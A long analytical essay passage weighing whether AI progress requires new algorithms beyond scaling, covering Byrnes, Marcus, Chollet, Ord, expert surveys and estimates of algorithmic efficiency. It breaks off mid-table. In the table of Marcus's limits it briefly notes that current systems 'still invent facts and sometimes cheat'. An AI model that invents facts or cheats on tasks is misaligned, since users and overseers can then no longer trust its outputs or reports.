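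Byrnes concedes that nobody knows how the cortex works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about its layers, and the simulations based on them are toy models. He concludes that the cortex's algorithm is still undiscovered. But engineers may already have something equivalent without recognising it. One reader of the essay, who had modelled another part of the brain, thought that the cortex and a transformer do roughly the same kind of thing, building a predictive model of the world. On that view, LLMs lack what the deeper regions of the brain contribute.

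Byrnes illustrates the fourth premise by comparing LLMs with children. Deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language. He argues that an LLM trained on data without grammar would not start producing grammar. Another reader cited a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which networks that had never seen any text developed signals with consistent meanings when they had to cooperate in a simulated world. The experiment is evidence against the view that neural networks as such can't invent a language, but it doesn't contradict Byrnes's claim about imitation, because those networks learned by pursuing a goal.

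Byrnes's boldest guess is that one consumer graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He also says that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². An RTX 4090, which does 80 trillion operations a second, would need about eight years for that. But Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips, which could finish in just over three weeks.

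Byrnes does not defend the guess in the essay. One objection is that, by Moravec's estimate, storing the brain's connections would take 100 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 4,000 such cards. The objection fails if most connections hold nothing that the algorithm needs, but nobody knows whether this is true.

### Three replies to Byrnes

The first reply, against premise 4, is that LLMs no longer learn only by imitation. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Karpathy says models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps. Nobody has to give the model examples of these strategies. If the program can recognise a correct answer that no person has found, existing human knowledge does not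 limit what the model can learn.

In February 2026 Byrnes told Liron, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that he had been wrong to say LLMs would "plateau". He said LLMs could keep improving, as chess programs do at chess, yet remain permanently worse than people in some respects. He admitted he would have underestimated what LLMs could do if he had been forced to guess beforehand. He still thought they struggled more with tasks further from their training data.

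Later results in mathematics are evidence against that expectation. Genewein and colleagues list several open problems that models settled in 2026, and no book contained the answers for them to imitate. Premise 4 may still describe where most of a model's knowledge comes from, but the limit Byrnes attached to it does not hold in mathematics. It could hold where answers can't be checked automatically. Byrnes's example of what LLMs will never do is to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

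Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, made the second reply. He accepts that intelligence might have a simple core but denies that a simple principle gives quick results. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet getting this far took many years of research. This objection applies not to any of the five steps but to the further claim that only 0 to 30 person-years of work would separate the first impressive version of the new algorithm from superintelligence.

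Greenblatt expects early versions to be inefficient and to run on huge clusters of chips. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody would use such a cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research. Another commenter added that evolution proceeds by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate improvements. A third replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a finished one part by part may find that nothing works until the last part is in place.

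The third reply is that, even if the premises are true, the new piece may be added to an LLM, whereas Byrnes reads step 5 as the discovery of a replacement. Greenblatt points out that almost any learning method can be mixed with imitation, and that developers would do so because it brings useful results sooner. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, whereas a system trained to imitate would start saying it too. He also argues, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, that copying people cannot teach a network how to go on learning. A commenter there mentions recent work in which one network uses an AI system's past experience to immediately generate a small set of extra weights for it. This doesn't refute Byrnes, because it isn't imitation, but it is a learning mechanism that attaches to an existing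 LLM.

The third reply matters most for choosing between the readings. If the brain's method turns out to be an add-on to an LLM, then Byrnes was right that a discovery was missing, and the middle reading describes that discovery better than the weak one does.

### Adding explicit symbols

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, thinks they are missing something that symbolic AI had from the start. He illustrates it with a very simple task. A network has to copy four-digit binary numbers, and every number in its training set ends in 0:

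- 0110 → 0110
- 1010 → 1010
- 1100 → 1100

Suppose people and a standard neural network learn to copy four-digit binary numbers from examples that all end in 0. When tested on 1111, people answer 1111, but the network answers 1110. The fourth input was always 0 during training, so gradient descent never changed the weights leading from it, and the fourth output learned only to be 0. People seem to learn a rule with a variable, that the answer is x for any x, so they can apply it to values they haven't seen before.

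Marcus therefore proposes a hybrid, which researchers call neurosymbolic AI. Neural networks would handle perception and other tasks where the patterns are hard to write down. Explicit symbols would represent variables, rules and facts about particular things, and the system would start with some built-in knowledge. Even when he listed ten limits of deep learning in 2018, Marcus called it one useful tool among several.

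Francesca Rossi of IBM, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), suggests a milder version of the hybrid. She told Brodsky, in *Beyond big models*, that a language model might generate an answer and a symbolic component could then check whether it makes sense. Programs that reason by fixed rules can guarantee that a conclusion follows from its premises, which a language model alone can't do.

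Many systems in 2026 already combine neural networks with symbolic software. A coding agent runs the programs it writes in an ordinary interpreter, which executes them exactly. In mathematics, a model writes a proof in Lean, a formal language, and Lean's checker accepts or rejects every step. DeepMind described AlphaGeometry, its 2024 system for olympiad problems, as neurosymbolic because it joined a language model to an engine that makes logical deductions. Marcus has said that models that run code vindicate his view.

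Marcus deserves some of the credit, because researchers who expected networks to do everything internally did not predict how much models would gain from a code interpreter. But the interpreter and the proof checker are ordinary software, much of it older than AlexNet. If connecting them to an LLM is enough, then combining networks with symbols was an engineering task, and the strong reading still stands. In his older proposal, Marcus went further and wanted variables in every step of the system's own reasoning, not only in tools it can call.

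To show that tools are insufficient, a critic would need to find failures that tools can't repair. These are most likely to occur in translating between the world and symbols. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement captures the question somebody wanted answered. The two are usually close for a theorem about prime numbers, but for a question such as whether a hospital should change its discharge policy, most of the work is deciding what to formalise, and in today's systems the neural network does that alone.

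### Searching for programs

Chollet created the deep learning library Keras. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper from 2019, he argued that researchers confuse intelligence with skill. A developer can give a machine almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with. Leaving out several refinements, his formula is

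intelligence = average over many tasks of: difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

The difficulty increases as a task differs more from what the system has prepared for. Suppose two systems with little built-in knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 2 million. The first scores about 100,000 times as high. The full version measures all three quantities as amounts of information, defined by the length of the shortest program that could do a given job. No general procedure can find that length, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for calculating scores.

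By this definition, a list of what a model can do is weak evidence of its intelligence, because the model's training data might contain similar tasks. Chollet built the ARC puzzles to reduce that problem. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids and has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't establish what transformative AI requires. A system that needs 2 million games to learn what a person learns in 20 is unintelligent by that definition, but a company could still train it once and sell a billion copies. Efficient learning is necessary only where experience is scarce or expensive, or where tasks change faster than developers can retrain their models.

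Chollet proposes program search as a remedy. Suppose a designer provides 50 basic operations on grids, such as "find the largest shape" or "reflect". A rule is then a short program, such as one that finds the largest shape, reflects it and colours it red. The computer tries many programs and keeps those that turn every example input into the right output. This needs very few examples, because a short program that fits three input-output pairs exactly is unlikely to do so by luck.

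The number of possible programs grows very fast with their length. With 50 operations to choose from at each step, there are 50⁸ programs of eight steps, or about 39 trillion. Chollet wants a neural network to supply the intuition about which operations to try. If it could narrow the choice to five plausible operations at each step, only 5⁸ programs would remain, or about 390,000, which an ordinary computer can test quickly. In 2025 he co-founded a company, Ndea, to develop this combination of neural networks and program search.

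LLMs can already do a version of program search. In 2024 Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each ARC puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples, which gave much better results than asking the model directly for the answer. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the puzzles later that year, Chollet guessed that it was searching through programs written in ordinary language, in its chains of reasoning. If he was right, reinforcement learning had produced a form of program search that nobody designed.

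Outside puzzles, the hard part is choosing the basic operations. A person can list useful operations on a coloured grid, but nobody has a comparable list for negotiating a contract. A system would have to invent its own operations and add more as it solved new problems. Chollet hopes to build systems that do this. He also blames OpenAI for slowing the search for alternatives. He thinks it set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years by ending open publication at the leading laboratories and drawing everyone into work on LLMs. That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the alternatives would have worked.

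### Generalising in a new direction

Critics often say that neural networks only interpolate between their training examples. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes this criticism precise by treating each known example as a point in space and asking where a new point lies. He adds a third possibility, hyperpolation, to interpolation and extrapolation.

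Take two examples at (0, 0) and (2, 0):

- Interpolation is prediction at a weighted average of the examples, with no negative weights. The point (1, 0) is half of each.
- Extrapolation allows negative weights, as long as they all add up to 1. The point (4, 0) is −1 times the first example plus 2 times the second.
- Hyperpolation is prediction at a point that no such combination can reach. Every combination of these two examples has 0 as its second coordinate, so (1, 1) is out of reach.

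It seems impossible to know anything about a direction in which one has no data. Ord shows that it sometimes isn't. Suppose scientists measure a wavy curve along one line and find that it fits

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400))

The 400 in cos(√(x² + 400)) is an awkward constant. Replacing it with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), the circular ripple that spreads when a pebble falls into a pool. The original curve is a slice through this ripple, 20 units from its centre. Because the full pattern is simpler than the slice, the scientists have reason to believe in it, and they can use measurements along one line to predict heights all over the pool. When there is no simpler full pattern, many surfaces fit the slice equally well, and assuming that nothing changes in the new direction may be about the best they can do.

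Ord suggested that AI's lack of fundamental creativity was deeply connected to a weakness at hyperpolation. He cited as suggestive evidence the apparent absence of new results in mathematics or science from AI models. That observation was fair in 2024, but the proofs of 2026 mean it no longer holds. Those proofs don't show that AI has overcome the weakness, because a new theorem may combine known ideas in an ordinary way.

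Ord also found a case in which deep learning hyperpolates well. Some models turn a photograph into a few seconds of video. The photograph contains no information from any other moment, so time is a new direction. The models can do this because they were trained on many videos, each of which shows how a still scene continues. Ord describes them as learning "to generalise", rather than learning "a generalisation" as most systems do.

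It is hard to show that models lack the ability. AlexNet's training set had 1.2 million images, each described by about 150,000 numbers. Real photographs vary in so many small ways that weighted combinations of that many images can almost certainly produce every possible image, so by the strict definition AlexNet could never face a case of hyperpolation. Ord addresses this by letting the space covered by the training data curve, so that realistic images form a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. This matches the intuition better, but nobody can say exactly where the sheet for a large language model's training data ends. The complaint about interpolation has the opposite problem, because Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that in data with so many dimensions a new example almost never lies between the old ones, so networks that work at all are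 extrapolating.

A convincing test would therefore need data that the experimenters control. They could train networks on one slice of a known pattern, with one variable held constant, and then ask for predictions outside the slice. The whole pattern must be simpler than the slice, or those predictions would have no right answer. The experimenters would also need to compare errors at equal distances along the slice and away from it, and give people the same task. Ord also asks whether a few examples from just outside the slice would fix the failure. If they did, the weakness would matter little in practice.

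Marcus's copying task already meets most of these conditions. All the training numbers end in 0, so no combination of them gives 1111. The standard network fails, but a network that uses the same weights for each digit, as a convolutional layer does for each patch of an image, learns from the first three digits how to copy the fourth. The failure therefore comes from one design, not from deep learning as a whole. For the weak reading, a critic would have to find a failure that remains across different architectures, even after training on many other problems of the same kind and with access to a program that searches for formulas.

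### What AI researchers think of scaling

In March 2025 the AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, published a study of the field's future that included a survey of its community. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun, and Brodsky summarized it as the belief that deep learning alone isn't enough.

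The wording of the question doesn't support Brodsky's summary. The question is about scaling *current* approaches, so a researcher who expects one more idea as important as the transformer would choose "unlikely", and so would a researcher who expects deep learning to be abandoned. The answer is evidence against the strong reading, at least as expert opinion, but it doesn't help decide between the middle and weak readings. It also doesn't necessarily mean that respondents doubt existing methods could lead to transformative AI, since systems could transform society while falling short of what some respondents meant by AGI.

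According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part in the survey. About 20% were students, 67% were mainly affiliated with universities and 19% worked in corporate research, so staff of the leading laboratories can have made up only a small part of the sample. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% figure is based on answers from about 150 to 260 people.

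One answer in the chapter on reasoning bears more directly on Marcus's proposal. When asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% of respondents said at least half. But most of these respondents work on reasoning, and the percentage has no clear meaning, since an LLM that writes a proof for Lean to check could count as 5% or 95% symbolic.

The survey also predates most of the reasoning models and agents that now inform the debate. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 survey round in which AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public gave dates for AGI and considered what might enable or block it. The dates don't show which technical route a respondent expects, since Byrnes and a believer in scaling could both name 2035.

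An older poll gives a reason for caution about expert opinion on methods. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013, around the time of AlexNet's victory, and asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that cognitive science came first with 47.9%, followed by artificial neural networks with 39.6%, large datasets with 35.5%, and methods completely unknown at the time with 32.5%.

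## How much of the progress since 2012 came from new ideas

The researchers in that poll had to guess which methods would matter. Others have since measured how much of the progress came from larger computers and how much from better methods. If most of it came from larger computers, the strong reading gains support, because companies can keep building them, but if it came from a few large ideas, AI may need another one.

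Growth in compute is easier to measure than the contribution of new ideas. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates that training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. As of mid-2026, the largest training run of known size was for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is about a billionfold increase in 13 years, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI finds the same rate for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. Companies achieved this growth by buying better chips, running more of them at once and running them for longer.

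### Effective compute

Better methods let the same computer do more. Researchers combine the two effects in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the number of times less compute that new methods need to reach the same result as old ones. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, worked out an example for 2012 to 2018. The compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and they estimated that methods had become 25 times as efficient:

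300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

With 2012 methods, matching the largest runs of 2018 would therefore have taken 7.5 million times the compute of the largest runs of 2012. Because the two factors multiply, counting doublings is the fairest way to compare them. The 300,000-fold increase in compute is about 18 doublings and the 25-fold gain in efficiency is between four and five, so better methods supplied about a fifth of the growth.

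### Three measurements

The figure of 25 came from an experiment on image recognition. Hernandez and Brown trained AlexNet and a series of later networks, and counted the operations each needed to reach AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. The best network of 2018 needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the images and each pass took half the computation. The compute required had fallen by half every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement.

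The result depends somewhat on when AlexNet's training stopped. AlexNet reached nearly all of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. A bigger problem is that the measurement starts only once a model has reached the target accuracy, so it leaves out AlexNet's advance over earlier methods, which might have needed an enormous amount of compute to match it. Hernandez and Brown therefore expected their figure to be too low.

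Erdil and Besiroglu analyzed published ImageNet results statistically instead of retraining old networks. They fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year. They credited better methods with any improvement over time that remained after accounting for compute and data. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

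They also compared pairs of networks, dividing the credit for the newer one's improvement among compute, data and methods. Each factor's share depends on the order in which the three are upgraded, so they averaged over all six orders, which gives the Shapley value. Methods accounted for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 network, but only 25% between two later networks, as scale became more important with growing budgets.

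The best-known figure for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from the 2022 scaling law, but let each parameter and each token count for more every year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14. Over eleven years, or 132 months, this implies:

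132 ÷ 8 = 16.5 halvings, and 2^16.5 ≈ 90,000

Ho and colleagues give 22,000-fold for the shorter period from 2014 to 2023. Small errors in the rate compound over such a long period. If the compute needed for a given performance halved every 14 months, the gain would be only about 700-fold, while halving every 5 months would make it about 90 million-fold. No pair of models in their data directly showed a gain of even 10,000-fold.

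Even with methods improving this fast, scaling contributed more to performance. Physical compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023, and Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the performance gains to scaling. They estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress in methods, but the interval around that factor runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

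This estimate is the most quoted number in the field, but it could be far too high or far too low. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since become more doubtful about it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he explains that it is based on the assumption that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill calculated that this could have made the measured rate up to nine times too high. Ho still guesses that progress is now about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, if one includes the training that follows pretraining.

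### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the particular ideas behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small transformer and changed one part at a time back to an older version, then measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They tested:

- the simple function inside each unit
- the way the model keeps track of word order
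- normalisation
- the optimiser, which is the particular version of gradient descent
- the schedule for changing the step size during training

Most of these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the change from LSTMs to transformers, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data. For small models, the total gain was still less than 100-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

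They next trained three kinds of network at a range of sizes: an LSTM, a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer with the parts that were common in 2017. For each kind they fitted a scaling law of the form

avoidable error = A × C^−α

where C is training compute and A and α are constants. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the modern transformer's avoidable error by 19%, but the LSTM's by only 14%. The two transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the small changes since 2017 are worth about as much on a large model as on a small one. The LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

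The other gain that grows with scale came from balancing model size and data. The first widely used scaling laws, published in 2020, implied that companies should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022, when they found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. Following the 2020 rule wastes little compute when the budget is small, but much more when it is large.

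Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated all this to a typical notable model of 2023, which used about 1.3 × 10²² operations:

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Both of the larger changes depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the doublings. Much of the apparently steady progress from new ideas may therefore have come from one idea, the 2017 transformer, whose benefits grew each year because companies kept spending more on compute. Measured progress also depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger transformers of the same design becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but its efficiency doesn't improve when compared with a standard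 transformer.

This gives some support to the strong reading, because it means that AI advanced quickly for years without many large discoveries. But one architecture supplied most of the gain in efficiency, as someone who holds the middle reading would expect. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. Their evidence is about how much compute a network needs to learn to predict text, so it can't show that transformative AI requires such an architecture.

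The numbers are also uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation extends to more than 100,000 times the compute of the LSTM runs. Changing the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by up to a quarter either way could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also bring their performance closer to the transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues put their total 6.5 times below the earlier estimate, but they compare eleven years of progress with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues gave for nine. At the eight-month rate, the shortfall over eleven years is more than 25-fold.

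### Replies in 2026, and the role of data

Ho called the extrapolation heroic but found the idea of scale-dependent gains plausible. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how much the gains depend on scale. They credited mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network runs for each token, with a fixed twofold gain, while two other studies found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that kept growing with compute. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought calculated that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, rather than about every 7 months with the actual growth in training runs. Nearly all of the slower progress would still have come from the transformer.

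Some economists' models of AI progress multiply the quality of algorithms by compute, as the definition of effective compute does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this and offers an extreme alternative, in which a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough compute to exploit it. It treats as conclusive the evidence that past gains from algorithms were greater at large scale. That seems too strong, because the evidence relies so heavily on extrapolation from tiny models.

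Ho's main alternative explanation is better data. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. Over the same period, companies moved from training on loosely selected web pages to training on heavily filtered and often machine-written text, and they have spent billions of dollars on data.

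Patel and Han (2026) tested this explanation in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took seven published recipes for building and training a model, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, and seven public text collections from the same years. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by only 3.7. Together they cut it by about 15, rather than the 44 expected if the gains multiplied, so the two improvements overlap, as the parts in Gundlach's experiment did.

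Every recipe in the experiment used a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the gain from the transformer itself, the largest idea of the period. Patel and Han also warn that filtering probably matters more for small models, which have less room for useless text. They think newer recipes were mainly valuable for keeping very large training runs from breaking down, which an experiment at this size can't measure. Even so, their result favours the strong reading for the years after 2019, since Amodei's list of what matters includes data quality.

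### Turning problems into prediction

All of these studies compare ways of doing a given task, such as labelling photographs or predicting text, so they can't measure the value of choosing that task. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild argues that this choice was itself a large part of the progress. In *The New Associationism* (2026), he claims that the main successes of deep learning all rely on supervised learning, or training on examples with known correct answers.

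AlexNet is the simplest case, because people had written the correct answers by hand. Researchers later found ways to produce them without human labels:

- In language, the correct answer is the next word of the text.
- In image generation, engineers add random noise to a picture and train a network to predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new picture appears.
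- In Go and chess, DeepMind's AlphaZero looked ahead through possible moves to improve on its network's first suggestion, then trained the network to suggest the better move.

Rothschild accepts that hardware and data were important, but writes that they "would have counted for little without the prior conceptual work". He also concedes that one can describe almost any problem as supervised learning if the description doesn't have to be useful. He thinks the achievement was finding descriptions that give a network precise enough feedback to learn from.

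His argument is most persuasive for images and games, where researchers developed these methods after AlexNet. It is weaker for language. Around 1950, Claude Shannon studied how well people could predict the next letter of a text, and in 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published a neural network that predicted the next word. After 2012, researchers scaled up this old task and were surprised by how much else a network learns from it.

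Rothschild's argument still draws attention to the need to invent objectives, which the strong reading can obscure. Amodei lists a suitable objective as one of seven ingredients, but somebody had to invent a workable one for each new kind of problem. More compute doesn't help where nobody has found a workable objective, as with judging which new mathematical concepts will prove fruitful.

### The cost of reinforcement learning

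Much of the progress after 2024 came from reinforcement learning, which most of the measurements above leave out. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the change to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. In October 2025, Toby Ord asked how much more progress reinforcement learning could produce.

Ord started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's scores on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. The score rose from about 20% to 80% when the model used 100 times as much compute to think about each answer, but only from about 33% to 66% when OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. By that measure, reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking. The results for o3 were similar, rising from about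 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Using other estimates of how pretraining compares with longer thinking, Ord calculated that reinforcement learning compute would need to grow about a millionfold to give a similar improvement.

The early gains from reinforcement learning were nevertheless cheap, because companies started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, it added perhaps 1% to the cost of training o1 and 10% for o3. By Grok 4, xAI was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If each counts as one unit, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, so the whole training run costs 5.5 times as much. Ord concluded that this cheap growth was nearly over and that most further gains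 would have to come from longer thinking, which costs money every time somebody uses the model.

Ord's estimate relies heavily on one contest and on charts without numbers on the compute axis. It also assumes that the method stays the same. A year later, AI progress had not slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index of model ability in November 2026 and scored above the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models. If Ord was right about the old method, something else must have kept progress going. It could have been larger pretraining runs, better data, longer thinking or new reinforcement learning techniques, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

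### Chips that were already available

Some of the recent growth in compute came from redirecting existing chip production to AI, which companies can do only once. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mostly for video games. Chipmakers could adapt the designs and switch that production to AI. The essay's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022 looks too high, because Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, gives a rate of 3.3-fold a year, which comes to less than 200-fold by the spring of 2026.

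The leading laboratories have also increased their share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their chip supply could grow only about as fast as total production. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and other capital investment, so speeding up production would require dramatic economic changes.

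Longer training runs are another source of compute growth that will end. Epoch AI found that their length has increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Developers planning a run of more than about nine months would usually do better to start later with better chips and methods, and leading runs should reach that limit around 2027. Without the increase in length, training compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

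New capacity has grown more slowly than that since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year according to Bogaart and colleagues. If training compute slowed to the same rate, a 100-fold increase would take five years instead of about three. The strong reading could still be true, since it doesn't set a date. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, efficiency gains would slow as well, because so many of them came from using the transformer at ever larger scale.

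## Which abilities once thought missing have arrived

Critics' lists of missing abilities are more useful than measurements of compute and efficiency for checking which abilities have arrived. If critics wrote a list before the outcome was known, they couldn't have picked the items to suit the result. Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning in 2018. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, named four missing breakthroughs in 2019. Chollet built his ARC tests to measure a single ability, learning new tasks efficiently.

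### Marcus's ten limits

*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) gives concrete examples for most of the limits it describes, so people can check them against later systems. In the table, "arrived" means that systems in late 2026 routinely do what those examples required.

| Limit in 2018 | Systems in late 2026 | Change of method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data, while people can learn an invented word from one definition | Can use an invented word after one definition, but only after training on trillions of words | Larger pretraining on text | Partly arrived |
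| Learns shallow patterns that don't transfer to slightly different situations | Learn unfamiliar computer games, but transfer less well to physical tasks | Pretraining, then reinforcement learning on varied tasks | Partly arrived |
| Has no natural way to handle nested structure, such as a clause inside a clause | Write long programs and formal proofs, which are full of nested parts | The transformer, with more data and compute | Arrived |
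| Can't infer what a text leaves unsaid, such as who will leave in "John promised Mary to leave" | Answer such questions routinely and combine evidence from many documents | Pretraining, then reasoning training | Arrived |
| Is opaque, because its parameters have no labels that people can read | Are still opaque, though their written reasoning gives a partial view | Written chains of reasoning | Not arrived |
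| Makes little use of prior knowledge, including common sense and physics | Draw on knowledge of almost every subject | Pretraining on text | Arrived |
| Doesn't distinguish causes from correlations | Work out what their actions cause in small games, with less evidence from messier settings | Reinforcement learning in which the model acts | Partly arrived |
| Assumes a stable world, like the rules of Go | Look up current facts, but keep the same weights after release | Search tools and longer contexts | Partly arrived |
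| Gives answers that people can't fully trust | Still invent facts and sometimes cheat | Reasoning training and automatic checks | Not arrived |
| Is hard to build reliable products with | Run large commercial products, without guarantees of how they will behave | Training to follow instructions, plus software that checks the results | Partly arrived |

Marcus had good evidence at the time. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 neural networks fell from 75% to 36%. Another team found that a network trained on the video game Breakout failed when they changed the paddle's height on the screen.

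His forecast of what would fix these problems was less accurate. He posed questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and concluded that human-level flexibility would require entirely different tools alongside deep learning. He also wrote that no training set would tell a machine how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, but a large enough collection of web pages turned out to cover both this and the salad question.

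The three abilities that have fully arrived came mostly from training transformers on much more text. Google researchers had already introduced the transformer about half a year before Marcus wrote his article. He described deep learning mainly as a way to classify patterns, and left its other uses outside the article's scope. He thought open-ended language could not be treated as classification, since the number of possible sentences has no limit. Language models avoid that difficulty by choosing one token at a time from a fixed list. But he did name learning without human labels as the first of four directions worth exploring, and text prediction is a form of it.

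Marcus traced most of the ten limits to one fault, that networks generalise poorly to cases outside the region covered by their training examples. The results since 2018 don't disprove this, because training on the whole internet may have enlarged the region so much that few everyday questions now fall outside it. But if so, the fault was much less of an obstacle than he expected. Marcus acknowledged that a world with infinite data and computing power might have little need for any other technique.

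Two limits remain in full, opacity and untrustworthy answers, and neither is an ability in the usual sense. Opacity alone would not prevent a system from transforming society, since people already rely on experts whose thinking they can't inspect. Untrustworthy answers matter more, because if a person has to check everything a machine produces, the work of checking offsets some or all of the labour the machine saves.

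### Russell's four breakthroughs

Russell made his list in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of advanced AI. He argued that software was holding AI back, and The Next Web's *Human Compatible* (2020) quotes him as writing that a focus on raw computing power "misses the point entirely". He thought superintelligence needed several major breakthroughs and put it at about eighty years away. Robin Hanson's review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, reproduces the passage with that estimate.

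The table adds Chollet's ability to the four that Russell named.

| Missing ability | Systems in late 2026 | Change of method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
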